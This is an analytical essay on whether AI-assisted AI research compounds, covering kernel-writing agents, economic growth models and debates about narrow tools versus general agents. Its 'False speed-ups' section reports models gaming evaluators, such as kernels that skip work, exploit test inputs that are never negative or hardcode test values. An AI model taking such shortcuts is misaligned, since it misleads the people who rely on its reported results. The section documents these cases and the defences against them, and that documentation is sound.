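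Individual kernels ran 1.25 to 17 times as fast as the PyTorch baselines, according to the research paper. Sometimes having a kernel at all matters more than how fast it is. If MTIA lacks a kernel for one step in preparing the data, Meta has to run that step on separate machines. In one case, the extra network traffic added 10 to 20 milliseconds to a request that had to finish in under 100.

KernelEvolve's feedback loop is only partly closed. Language models such as Claude 4.5 and GPT-5 write its kernels, but many of those kernels speed up advertising models, which doesn't improve the language models. Meta also trains smaller kernel-writing models on records of earlier searches. It says better models need fewer search steps and produce better training data for their successors, but it gives no measurements from successive rounds.

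### Learning to program a new chip

Language models are much worse at writing code for chips that rarely appear in their training data. *A Case Study of a Multi-Agent Kernel-Optimization Loop* (Chun, 2026) cites a test in which GPT-5.2 solved 92 per cent of basic tasks in CUDA, Nvidia's programming language, within four tries. For an accelerator with little public code, it solved 14 per cent.

Chun's team tried to overcome this problem in a competition in September 2026. The team had 12 days to speed up three kernels from Gemma-4-12B, an open Google language model, on RNGD, an accelerator from the Korean company FuriosaAI. Up to 36 agents worked at once, using Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

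Before optimising anything, the agents studied the chip. They summarised the manual for its programming language, then checked the summary's 716 citations and corrected the 33 that did not fully support the text. They also ran small experiments on the hardware. In one, the chip's two halves together loaded data only 1.47 times as fast as one half alone, so the halves must share a bottleneck. The agents used their failed attempts to compile 141 rules about what the compiler and the chip would accept. When the organisers released new software halfway through, the agents retested the rules, but 45 remained unverified.

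Some agents then proposed new designs for whole kernels, while others made one change at a time to the best version so far. At first, the team chose among candidates by the compiler's predicted running times, but these were misleading. Four changes with predicted gains of 6.7 to 14 per cent gained at most 2.7 per cent on the chip. Early in the run, repeated timings of the same program also varied by up to 12.6 per cent, so the team later compared each candidate with the current best kernel up to 11 times.

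The agents wrote all the code for the kernels and for the loop itself. A human operator requested or approved the loop's code and could set tasks. Near the end, the operator told the agents to stop exploring and refine their best candidates.

The final kernels were on average 9.3 times as fast as the organisers' versions, and the team ranked 7th of 79 on the public leaderboard, which was not an official ranking. Chun also compared each kernel with the estimated minimum time needed to load its weights:

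| Kernel | Original time, as a multiple of the minimum | Final time, as a multiple of the minimum | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention inputs | 4.6 | 1.22 | 3.75 |
| Attention output | 14.0 | 1.25 | 11.17 |
| Feed-forward block | 21.3 | 1.11 | 19.16 |

All three kernels finished fairly close to the minimum, so their speed-ups differ mainly because some of the originals were much slower than others. The feed-forward kernel improved most because it started out slowest. How close each kernel came to the minimum is better evidence of the agents' skill than the 9.3-fold average speed-up.

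Chun doesn't report what the loop cost or how many tokens it used. He ran it only once, with all its parts, so the results don't show how much the initial study of the chip contributed, or whether fewer agents would have done as well. Still, the agents produced efficient kernels for a sparsely documented chip in under two weeks, which could make it easier for a new chip company to compete with Nvidia.

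### False speed-ups

A kernel that skips part of its work can look extremely fast if the test doesn't detect the omission. The best-known case involves the AI CUDA Engineer, an agent that the Japanese company Sakana AI announced in February 2025. A fault in how the test program handled memory let some of the agent's kernels avoid the correctness check, so their reported speeds were invalid. Sakana revised its report the same month and later published a stricter benchmark called robust-kbench.

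This can happen without any intention to cheat, because the search keeps whatever scores best. If a flaw in the evaluator allows higher scores than legitimate solutions can earn, a long enough search is likely to find it, and a better search may find it sooner.

KernelBench had a similar weakness. Its random test inputs were all between 0 and 1, and GPT-5.5 used this fact when it wrote a kernel for ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others alone. With no negative numbers in the test, the kernel could return its input unchanged, and it scored a 374-fold speed-up. If the other 99 kernels in a set of 100 only matched PyTorch's speed, this one result would raise the geometric mean, the usual average for speed-ups, by 6 per cent.

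Zhang and colleagues added hidden tests that multiply the inputs by 3, by 0.01 and by −1. Multiplying by −1 exposes the false ReLU kernel. On single operations, the hidden tests alone reduced GPT-5.5's average from 1.37 to 1.17 times PyTorch's speed. Across all tasks, they and the TF32 baseline together reduced it from 1.43 to 0.88, and no model in the comparison matched PyTorch on average at any level of difficulty.

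Despite that average, GPT-5.5's kernels can be useful because they beat PyTorch on about half the tasks. A developer can use them for those tasks and PyTorch for the rest. But Zhang and colleagues also found that 28 per cent of GPT-5.5's correct kernels needed more memory than PyTorch, which could stop a large model from fitting on the chip. The study allowed no revision after testing, so its results don't show what a search agent could achieve.

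Tehrani and colleagues encountered different shortcuts while training GPT-5. Some of the model's programs called PyTorch's own operation, then passed the answer through a kernel that did nothing. Others ran a kernel and ignored its output. To catch these, the researchers used a program to check whether the submitted code could reach a custom kernel, then a language model to look for known tricks. The first check alone would miss a kernel that runs but does nothing useful.

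Chun's agents also proposed shortcuts, such as writing values from the competition's fixed test inputs directly into the kernels. The team accepted these at first to see how far they could raise its score, and told the language model that judged the code to allow them. The organisers then introduced more varied inputs, which Chun judged would have broken 6 of the team's 10 shortcuts. The team briefly used the other four, then banned all the shortcuts. Chun counts them as cheating and excludes them from the results.

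More varied tests make such shortcuts harder but can't rule them out. In their survey *Large Language Models for AI Infrastructure*, Shen, Huang and Dong (2026) point out that passing a test does not guarantee that code is correct in general. For important kernels, developers can have experts prove that the new code gives the right answer for every input, as Google did with AlphaEvolve's attention kernel. The survey also notes that most methods work within a single stage of AI infrastructure, and that the link from chip design to kernel writing is still unexamined.

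## Whether the gains compound

Many small improvements can combine into a large one even if none of them helps to produce the next. In the NanoGPT speedrun, programmers try to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans* reports that 82 successive improvements made the training 33 times faster, an average of about 4.4 per cent each. The gains multiplied because each version kept the earlier improvements.

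METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, estimated that each 1 per cent improvement took people about 16 hours of work, most of it on ideas that failed. A feedback loop would lower that figure, because the faster program would help people find the next improvement. The speedrun may contain a weak loop, since shorter training runs let people test more ideas in a day. But good ideas also get harder to find, and an average over the whole project can't separate the two effects.

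The same problem affects most of the earlier cases:

| Case | Part improved | Local gain | Gain to the whole process | Length of one cycle | Evaluator | Did the gain feed back? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic differentiation | Calculating gradients | About 14 times faster than nudging, with 50 variables | Not measured | Years between frameworks | None needed, since the rules are exact | Yes, through people who wrote new frameworks |
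| Autoresearch | Training code and settings | About 11% less training time | The same, for a very small model | Minutes per trial | Prediction error | Not shown |
| SAM 3's data engine | Labelling images | About 4 times faster | Not measured | Not published | AI checkers and people | Yes, within image segmentation |
| AlphaFold 2 | Training data | Considerably better accuracy | Not measured | One round only | The network's own confidence | Yes, once |
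| OpenAI's Jalapeño chip | Two arithmetic units | 10–13% less cell area | Not published | Over two years (estimate) | Design software, then finished chips | Too late for the next chip |
| AlphaEvolve | One kernel in Gemini's training | 23% faster | 1% less training time | Months | Timing on TPUs | Reached Gemini's training, with no second round measured |
| KernelEvolve | Kernels at Meta | 1.25 to 17 times as fast | Over 25% faster training for one model | Hours | Correctness tests and timing | Mostly not, since advertising models don't write kernels |

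Only three rows give a figure for a whole process, and one of those is for a tiny model. None has measurements from two complete rounds of feedback. The segmentation models come closest, because SAM helped to label data for SAM 2 and both helped with SAM 3. But Meta made the task harder each time, so the labelling speeds for the three models aren't directly comparable.

### The arithmetic of a feedback loop

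Suppose an improvement speeds up AI development by g per cent, and the faster development then leads to a further gain of k times g. If every later round passes on the same fraction, the total is

g + kg + k²g + … = g/(1 − k)

as long as k is below 1. If k is 1 or more, the sum grows without limit. Here is an invented example that starts with a gain of 10 per cent:

| k | Second round | Third round | Fourth round | Eventual total |
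|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 11.1% |
| 0.5 | 5% | 2.5% | 1.25% | 20% |
| 0.9 | 9% | 8.1% | 7.3% | 100% |
| 1.2 | 12% | 14.4% | 17.3% | No limit |

The formula adds percentage gains instead of multiplying them, so it is accurate only for small gains. But it shows that a feedback loop can be valuable without its gains growing without limit. With k at 0.9, the total gain is ten times the original improvement.

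The value of k depends on every link in the loop. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calculates a loop's strength by multiplying the strengths of its links, so one weak link can make the whole loop weak. Suppose, for illustration, that AlphaEvolve's 1 per cent saving in Gemini's training makes the next model 0.1 per cent better at finding improvements, and that each 1 per cent of extra skill leads to a further saving of 0.5 per cent. The second-round saving is then 0.05 per cent, so k is 0.05 and the savings eventually total about 1.05 per cent.

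*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a similar quantity, a "reproduction number" that compares the strength of feedback with the rate at which further progress gets harder. As with a disease, growth feeds on itself when the number is above 1. Fast progress alone doesn't show that growth is feeding on itself, because hiring and new chips can also produce it. Progress can still be slow when growth does feed on itself. With k at 1.05, for example, gains that start at 1 per cent per round take about 14 rounds to reach 2 per cent.

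If each of those 14 rounds took a month, people would notice the change within about a year. With chips, at the earlier estimate of 28 months per cycle, 14 rounds would take more than 30 years.

In practice k will also change from round to round. Making Gemini's kernel 23 per cent faster a second time would save less training time than the first improvement did, and would probably take more work. A better model has to include both effects.

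### A model of research growth

Economists often use a model that Charles Jones published in 1995. For AI it can take this form:

dA/dt = θ × R^λ × A^(1−β)

A is the quality of AI software, measured by how little computing it needs. If A doubles, developers can get the same performance with half the computing. The left side is the rate at which A increases. R is research effort, and θ is a constant that sets the overall speed.

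The exponent λ allows for people getting in one another's way or duplicating work. If λ is 0.5, a lab needs four times as many researchers to make progress twice as fast. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

growth rate = θ × R^λ × A^(−β)

With β above zero and a fixed research team, growth slows as A rises. Now suppose AI systems do the research. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many of these systems, so R rises in proportion to A. Replacing R with cA, where c is a constant, gives

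growth rate = θ × c^λ × A^(λ−β)

Growth now speeds up as A rises only if λ/β exceeds 1. This ratio, often written r, is the returns to research effort. In an invented example where λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, r is 1.5, and each doubling of A raises the growth rate by about 15 per cent. If β is 0.9 instead, r is 0.67, and each doubling lowers the growth rate by about 19 per cent.

This calculation assumes that AI can do the entire research job. A narrow tool increases research effort by much less. If effort rises by s per cent when A rises by 1 per cent, the condition for acceleration becomes r × s > 1. A tool with an s of 0.05 would need returns above 20, far beyond any estimate below. Ten such tools working on different parts of research might raise s to 0.5, and returns above 2 would then be enough. This restates Drexler's case for many tools at many points, and it also shows how much of the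 research those tools would have to cover.

### Estimates of the returns to research effort

If software improves at a steady rate, the extra effort must exactly offset the growing difficulty. In the model, r then equals the growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of R. Researchers can estimate both growth rates using data from the period when people did nearly all the work.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, gathers estimates for several kinds of software. All but the last come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress:

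| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Computer vision | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.6 |
| Programs that solve logic problems | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

These figures are very uncertain. The range for computer vision, which Eth and Davidson consider the most relevant field in the table, is 0.8 to 2.4. The last row is their rough calculation, the typical 28 per cent yearly improvement in algorithms divided by the 7 per cent yearly growth in American programming jobs and computing degrees.

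Eth and Davidson then adjust the figures upward. Most of the figures measure only how much computing it takes to train a system, and leave out both later improvements, such as fine-tuning, and entirely new abilities. They think each omission could double the estimate, and arrive at a best guess of 1 to 4. But past researchers also had more computing power every year, which let them run more and larger experiments. With hardware held fixed, Eth and Davidson lower their guess to between 0.5 and 2, a range that includes both acceleration and slowdown.

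They illustrate the difference with an imaginary AI researcher that writes one paper a month. After two papers, software efficiency doubles and the same chips can run two such researchers. If the next doubling takes 6 papers and the one after takes 18, the three doublings last 2, 3 and 4.5 months, so progress slows. If they take only 3 and 4.5 papers, the times are 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months. Each doubling then takes three-quarters as long as the one before, and the earlier formula gives the total time for all of them:

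2/(1 − 0.75) = 8 months

Taken literally, the model predicts infinitely many doublings within eight months. Eth and Davidson expect physical limits to stop the doublings well before infinity, but they don't know how far away those limits are.

A loop that slows down can still produce large gains. If the first doubling took a month and r were 0.7, each doubling would take about 35 per cent longer than the last, and software would improve about 30-fold in the first year.

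Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, tried two ways of measuring research effort. When they counted published papers, their central estimates of r were above 1 for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. They also used data from OpenAI for 2022 to 2025, when its spending on computing grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while the efficiency of training language models roughly tripled each year. They gave computing two-thirds of the weight, based on its estimated share of research spending. With growth rates as natural logarithms, this gives

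r = 1.1/(0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

Neither measure is reliable. Language models use ideas from computer vision, so a measure based on papers about language leaves out some of the relevant effort. OpenAI also learns from academic research, which its own staff numbers and spending don't include. Ho and Whitfill suspect that academic research effort has grown more slowly than effort at the labs. If so, counting it would raise the estimate.

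They also doubt that the model works so far outside the conditions it was built for. Jones designed it for economies in which the number of researchers grows by a few per cent a year, but automated research could increase effort many times over within a few years. The model has no limit on how much work can happen at once, so with enough researchers it predicts enormous progress in five minutes, even though real researchers would have to wait for their experiments to finish.

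### Computing power as a bottleneck

AI can supply more ideas and more code without supplying more chips to test them on. How much this slows research depends on how well better thinking can replace experiments. Economists measure such substitution with the elasticity of substitution, σ. When σ is above 1, an abundant input can largely make up for a scarce one, but when σ is below 1, the scarce input limits output, however abundant the other is.

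Suppose labour and computing power have equal weight in research, and AI makes labour 100 times as plentiful while computing power stays the same. With σ at 2, research effort rises about 30-fold. With σ at 1, it rises 10-fold, and with σ at 0.5, it only doubles.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages over this period, and the labs used far more of it per employee. In the simplest version of the model, this strong response gives a σ of 2.58, so AI labour could replace a good deal of computing.

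But labs may need larger experiments as their models grow. Whitfill and Wu therefore made a second estimate, in which the input is the number of experiments close in size to the largest models. Each such experiment became more expensive relative to wages, even though each calculation became cheaper. This estimate put σ at −0.10. The theory doesn't allow a negative value, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra ideas are useless without extra experiments.

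The two results have opposite implications for a software-only explosion, and the data don't show which is right. There are only 27 yearly observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every lab's research computing was always a third of its training computing. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to experiments, and only 10 per cent to final training runs. A higher but constant ratio would not change the estimates of σ, but a ratio that changed over time could make both estimates wrong, and Whitfill and Wu warn that the second could be "badly wrong".

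Labs' investment choices give some reason to doubt a very low σ in the simple version. In the invented example with σ at 0.5, unlimited computing with a fixed staff would also at most double research effort. Yet labs have increased their computing power much faster than their staff for years, which would have been a poor investment if σ were that low. The second version explains their choices better, because larger models would require larger experiments just to keep research at the same pace.

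But the need for large experiments may not be permanent. Forethought points out that OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from training runs that used less than a thousandth of the computing. AI researchers might also catch mistakes before an experiment starts, or stop it once the answer is clear. More efficient software also reduces the computing each experiment needs, so a lab with fixed hardware could run more experiments over time.

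Ho and Whitfill work through the middle case, with σ at 1. Labour then has only a third of the weight, so extra AI labour gives only a third of the feedback. Their estimate of 0.96 falls to 0.32, and all their other central estimates fall below 1. With σ below 1, no realistic value of r would be enough, because research would depend almost entirely on the supply of computing. Epoch AI's researchers, quoted in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, say there is no good estimate of how strongly experiments and insight depend on each other. They expect some dependence because it is common in other parts of the economy.

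Tasks that only people can do create a similar limit. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) derives the most research that L human researchers could do with unlimited computing power, if AI can perform a share α of the tasks:

maximum research = L/(1 − α)^(1/(1−σ))

Here σ, which must be below 1, measures how well more work on one task makes up for less work on another. If σ is zero, the formula is the same as Amdahl's law. Narrow tools that could do a fifth of all research tasks would then raise output by at most 25 per cent. If σ is 0.5, the maximum is 56 per cent. Tools that could do nine-tenths of the tasks could raise output up to 10-fold if σ is zero and 100-fold if σ is 0.5. Making existing tools faster can't raise output beyond these limits, but extending the tools to new tasks raises the limits.

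### The 15 per cent threshold

Cunningham and colleagues combined several of these estimates to ask whether AI progress can now keep accelerating without more people or chips. They multiplied together the returns to research effort, the effect of better AI on research effort, and the effect of better software on AI's abilities. Acceleration sustains itself if the product exceeds 1.

They set the returns to research at 1, because software efficiency and research inputs had both been roughly tripling each year. To measure AI's abilities, they used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. Past data suggest that a 1 per cent improvement in software efficiency raises a model's score by about 0.065 points. To keep the loop going, this small rise would have to increase research effort by at least 1 per cent. A full point would therefore have to increase it by

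1%/0.065 ≈ 15%

Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7. By this calculation, Anthropic would have reached the threshold if switching to the newer model had made its research 15 per cent more productive.

The observed effect appears smaller than 15 per cent per point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI made engineers faster at all. In a later survey, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold increase over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point, compounded. A gain of 15 per cent per point would have raised productivity more than ninefold.

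Cunningham and colleagues conclude that feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" for self-sustaining acceleration. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. It also covers only engineers' work, and research depends on computing too. If labour has a third of the weight, as Ho and Whitfill estimate, making it four times as productive would increase research effort by only about 60 per cent, or 3 per cent per point.

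The threshold is just as uncertain as the observed effect. It would fall to about 8 per cent per point, below the 9 per cent estimate, if the returns to research were 2 instead of 1, and rise to about 31 per cent if they were 0.5. The observed effect may also be larger for recent models than for early ones, which a 16-point average would not show. Two of the paper's authors, writing for METR (2026), call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out an extended, rapid acceleration. The calculation also omits a slower loop, in which better AI earns more money, which companies spend on more chips.

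Even a loop that passes the threshold might produce only what Cunningham and colleagues call a "growth spurt". AI may quickly improve some parts of development but leave others almost unchanged, and by Amdahl's law those others would limit the total gain.

Some parts also have little room for improvement. If a kernel runs at half the maximum speed of the hardware, AI can make it at most twice as fast. The best kernel that Chun's agents wrote took 1.11 times its estimated minimum time, so its speed could increase by at most another 11 per cent. New training methods have no such obvious limit, but testing them takes much more compute than timing a kernel, so AI is strongest at kernel work, where the remaining gains may be smallest.

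*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent that optimises an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples. The comparison was prompted by the common observation that agents find only the low-hanging fruit, and the NanoGPT speedrun gives some support for that observation. METR asked six AI models to improve a version that already contained most of the known gains, and let each spend up to $10,000. The Decoder reports that AI agents have made only small contributions so far. Testing the models on an early version too would show how much of the difficulty came from the lack of easy improvements.

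### Lossy self-improvement

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert expects friction to prevent runaway progress. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, he accepts that AI models are becoming central to AI development and that this will change society profoundly. But in his view, true recursive self-improvement requires that models be able to keep improving themselves, that each generation bring a larger improvement than the last, and that the process not lose efficiency as it continues.

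Lambert thinks the third condition fails because adding agents and computing power produces more and more waste and repetition. In the research model, this corresponds to a low λ. He expects progress to look "more linear than exponential" in hindsight.

One reader of Interconnects asked whether this friction is permanent or just today's bottleneck. We can't answer that by measuring today's losses, because a better model might deal with them differently. If agents repeat one another's experiments because they keep poor records, better software could fix that within months. More agents won't speed up progress that depends on a three-month training run, although more efficient software might shorten the run.

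Lambert's third condition is also stricter than the mathematics requires, because the outcome depends on how much feedback remains after losses. A loop can lose half of every gain and still accelerate if the remaining half leads to a larger gain in the next round. A loop with k at 0.9 never runs away, but it still multiplies an improvement tenfold.

Whether growth looks linear depends partly on the measure. On the Epoch index, tripling software efficiency adds about 7 points. If efficiency tripled every year, the index would rise in a straight line even though efficiency was growing exponentially. Lambert and the people who expect an explosion would have to agree on a measure before they could use data to settle their disagreement.

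### Measurements from AI laboratories

AI companies now have large amounts of data on how much their staff use AI. According to Anthropic, its staff wrote code and documents themselves in the company's early days. Later they copied short snippets from chatbots, and by 2025 coding agents could write and edit entire files. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that lines of code merged per engineer per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026.

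Eight times as much code may be less than eight times as much progress, because AI may write longer programs for the same job, or engineers may add features they would once have considered not worth the effort. Anthropic's engineers reported a smaller, fourfold gain in productivity, and that figure is their own impression. A wider METR survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Such impressions can be wrong in direction as well as size. Joel Becker and colleagues tested experienced programmers in early 2025 and found that AI slowed them down when they thought it had sped them up, though the tools have improved greatly since then.

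OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, describes an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily AI spending rises from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. He guesses that the sharpest increase began when staff got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. Researchers presumably find the tools useful, but spending is an input to research, and if it rises faster than progress does, the returns to research effort are falling.

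Some measurements are closer to research itself. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Anthropic compared its models' choices with its researchers' choices at decision points in AI projects. Its 2025 models made the better choice half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64 per cent of the time in April 2026. Recent models also generally beat people who have 8 to 40 hours to work on optimisation problems, but they often fail at complicated debugging. These results suggest that AI can help with more of the research process than narrow tools could, but they don't measure the time saved on a complete project.

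The best test of whether the gains compound would be whether software efficiency is improving faster than before. Published estimates of the improvement are a factor of about 3 a year for the first stage of training, and 3.5 to 10 a year for all software improvements together. These studies used different methods and covered different things, so the higher figures don't establish that progress has sped up.

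Current estimates of the yearly improvement are also too imprecise to test the productivity claims. If every kind of research effort had suddenly quadrupled, with λ at 1, a threefold yearly improvement would initially become 81-fold. No published estimate comes near that. But if only labour became four times as productive, and labour has a third of the weight, the yearly improvement would rise from 3-fold to about 5.7-fold. That is within the range of current estimates, so an acceleration of this size could be hard to detect.

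Cunningham and colleagues list data that would help show whether the gains compound, including the computing power used to train models since 2024 and each lab's research spending on staff, experiments and AI use. A lab could also give randomly chosen teams more AI labour or more computing power and compare their progress. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster their teams would move with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

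### Hand-offs between stages

Company-wide figures don't show which improvements contributed to the result, and tests of individual tools usually cover only the tool's own output. Shen and colleagues divide AI infrastructure into seven stages: chip design, kernels, compilation, running models, managing clusters, supplying data and managing power. They looked for studies that took a language model's output from one stage and tested it at the next.

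Shen and colleagues found work on some of the links between areas. Researchers have tested AI-written kernels in the software that serves models to users, and others have used language models to redesign circuits to save power. But Shen and colleagues found no tests of the links from chip design to kernels or from data supply to power management. They also found little work on several everyday problems in training large models, such as saving a model's progress in case a machine fails, coping with slow machines, and loading data.

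These gaps matter because improvements at different stages can depend on each other. In the earlier example of multiplying two matrices on an Nvidia H200, a kernel with tiles 256 numbers wide needs 0.22 milliseconds to fetch its data and 0.14 for the arithmetic, and does both at once. If AI designs a circuit that halves the arithmetic time, the kernel still takes 0.22 milliseconds because it has to wait for memory. If AI rewrites the kernel to use tiles 512 wide, the time falls to 0.14 milliseconds on the old chip. With both the new circuit and the new kernel, it falls to 0.11. A test of the circuit alone would show arithmetic running twice as fast, while a test with the old kernel would show no gain.

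## How this differs from the growth of general-purpose models

Hand-offs between tools matter less when one system can work on both sides of them. A language model that rewrites a circuit can also rewrite the kernel that will run on it, while a program like AlphaChip can only place components. Progress through many narrow tools and progress in one general-purpose model differ in other ways too:

| | Many narrow tools | One general-purpose model |
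|---|---|---|
| Where the generality lies | In the collection, and in the people or software that connect the tools | In the model itself |
| How far a gain transfers | Mostly to similar tasks, unless the tool improves shared infrastructure | To many unrelated tasks, but unevenly |
| What a new task requires | Data, an evaluator and often a new model | A prompt or some further training, and a way to check the results |
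| How people measure progress | Running time, chip area, labelling accuracy | Averages over many tests |
| What slows it | Tasks that no tool covers, and tools that are close to their limits | Long training runs, and the supply of chips, power and data |

A narrow advance can benefit many fields if it improves something other developers share, as automatic differentiation did, but the gains from SAM mostly stayed within computer vision.

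A general-purpose model removes much of the work of starting a new task, but often not all of it. Some political scientists use ConfliBERT, a language model trained on texts about political conflict. For subjects that ConfliBERT doesn't cover, such as protests or treaties, *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?* (2026) recommends training a general model further on labelled examples. The paper finds that the result is often good enough, though researchers still have to label the examples themselves.

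Progress is easier to interpret for a narrow tool than for a general-purpose model. A kernel that takes half as long saves a definite amount of time, but a general-purpose model's average score over many tests can rise while a skill someone needs gets worse. If a new model gains 10 points on each of eight tests and loses 5 on each of two others, its average rises by 7 points, but it is worse for a company that needs the skill measured by one of those two.

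Narrow systems can also improve in shorter cycles. Meta retrained SAM 11 times while collecting masks, whereas a large language model may take months to train from scratch. But that one long training run can improve hundreds of skills.

### One kernel, two kinds of growth

The same improvement can help both kinds of system. Suppose engineers rewrite a common matrix-multiplication kernel so that it runs in four-fifths of the time. If the kernel takes up 30 per cent of the training time of a segmentation model and 50 per cent of the training time of a language model, the savings are

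0.30 × 0.2 = 6 per cent for the segmentation model

0.50 × 0.2 = 10 per cent for the language model

The two kinds of growth start to differ in the next round. The segmentation team gets a better model sooner, but that model can't write kernels. The language-model team gets a model that might write an even faster kernel, which would again save both teams time. The circuits that OpenAI's models improved for AMD could also benefit both kinds of model, because both run on graphics chips.

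Compression is an example of shared infrastructure serving a narrow purpose. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Nvidia built for programming contests. The team used a standard Nvidia recipe to store the model's numbers in 4 bits instead of 16, and had the model predict several tokens at a time. Together, these changes let each GPU produce 3.7 times as many tokens per second. The model's score from a single attempt at each problem fell from 59.4 to 52.8 per cent, but the team accepted the loss because the system could now make many more attempts before the contest ended.

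### Gwern's case for agents

Drexler thinks specialised tools will come first and can do everything a single general system could. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the independent writer Gwern Branwen argues that agents will outcompete such tools. He uses "tool" to mean a system that gives people information and leaves the action to them, like a map program that suggests a route, and "agent" to mean one that acts on its own, like a self-driving car.

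Part of his argument is economic and relies on Amdahl's law. Suppose an AI system takes ten seconds to propose a financial trade and a person takes ten seconds to approve it. If the system becomes ten times faster, the whole process takes 11 seconds instead of 20, and the person's approval accounts for 91 per cent of that time. A company therefore gains more by removing the person as the AI improves.

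People may also stop adding anything useful. Gwern gives the example of "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of computers. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked among the computer's suggestions. From around 2007, he writes, human mistakes, including slips of the mouse, increasingly decided games.

This is a strong argument against having a person approve every step, but people can supervise in other ways. In AlphaEvolve's kernel search, people wrote the evaluator beforehand and could check the winning program afterwards, and nobody had to judge the thousands of candidates in between. So a company can take people out of the fast part of a loop without building a general agent.

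Gwern also argues that acting makes a system more intelligent. A system that can choose its own training examples can concentrate on those that are difficult for it, and one that can decide how long to calculate can spend more time on hard problems. AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves in human games of Go, but it became superhuman by playing against itself, which took it into positions that the human games had never reached.

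Gwern adds a short proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, since an agent can always choose to do nothing except answer questions. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when to hold back. He also grants that agents are harder to build and can need much more computing power to train.

However, he defines actions very broadly, including a network's choice of which part of an image to examine and a program's choice of which architecture to test next. By this standard, Zoph and Le's controller was an agent, although it could only design small image networks. The argument therefore supports adaptive systems over fixed ones, and an adaptive system can be as narrow as any of Drexler's services.

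Later results have also weakened some of the examples. Gwern expected networks designed through reinforcement learning to outperform handmade ones, but later tests found that random search often did about as well as a trained controller. Language models acquired most of their broad knowledge by predicting a fixed collection of text, which is how he describes training a tool. He acknowledges that GPT-3 learned to imitate agents surprisingly well this way. Reinforcement learning has since added a great deal to what language models can do, so the best current systems rely on both methods.

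### Ngo's case for integration

The AI researcher Richard Ngo accepts more of Drexler's account. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), he expects AI services to be able to replace people in most intellectually demanding jobs well before anyone builds a single system that is superhuman at nearly everything. But he disagrees with Drexler about what happens after that.

One of Ngo's reasons is that many tasks don't divide neatly. To write his comments, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, and that impression changed as he wrote. It is hard to see how one service could understand the ideas while another wrote the comments. Developers could let a system learn its own internal divisions, but people might not be able to say what each part does, and Drexler's model requires services with known tasks. Ngo also points out that systems trained as a whole were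 already beating systems assembled from parts that people had specified.

He also argues that different jobs use many of the same abilities. A lawyer and an engineer both need to read, plan and notice contradictions, so it may be wasteful to train these abilities separately for each service. Here is an invented example. Suppose a specialised system costs $1 million to build, while a general model costs $50 million and then $200,000 to adapt to each task. For n tasks, the costs in millions are equal when

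n = 50 + 0.2n

n = 62.5

The general model becomes cheaper than specialised systems at 63 tasks. This calculation leaves out running costs, which can reverse the result. A small specialised model that handles billions of requests may save more than it cost to build.

Even if the services stay separate, something has to combine them. Ngo thinks a service able to direct the others on unfamiliar tasks would need a broad understanding of the world and might have to follow plans over long periods. Much of the collection's generality would then be in that one service. Drexler could also split this coordinator into smaller services, but they would have to work together as well as a single coordinator does.

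Finally, Ngo expects unified agents to overtake collections of services because they would have a more efficient internal structure and put more effort into improving themselves. This is the least supported part of his argument. His main precedent is humans, the only general intelligence we know of, who pursue open-ended goals. The history of technology is a precedent for the opposite view, since people have mostly built machines for particular jobs. Neither precedent includes competition between the two kinds of system.

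### Vinding and the long history of machines improving machines

The philosopher Magnus Vinding doubts that general intelligence would mark a sharp break. In *When Machines Improve Machines*, he argues that people have always used their newest tools to build the next ones, and that some of those tools already exceed human abilities. For example, no engineer could do by hand the calculations that go into a modern chip.

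He takes his main example from the software engineer Ramez Naam, who wrote in 2010 that Intel was already a self-improving superintelligence of a kind, because it designed new chips on computers that used its earlier chips. Yet Intel and Google both grew more slowly as they got larger.

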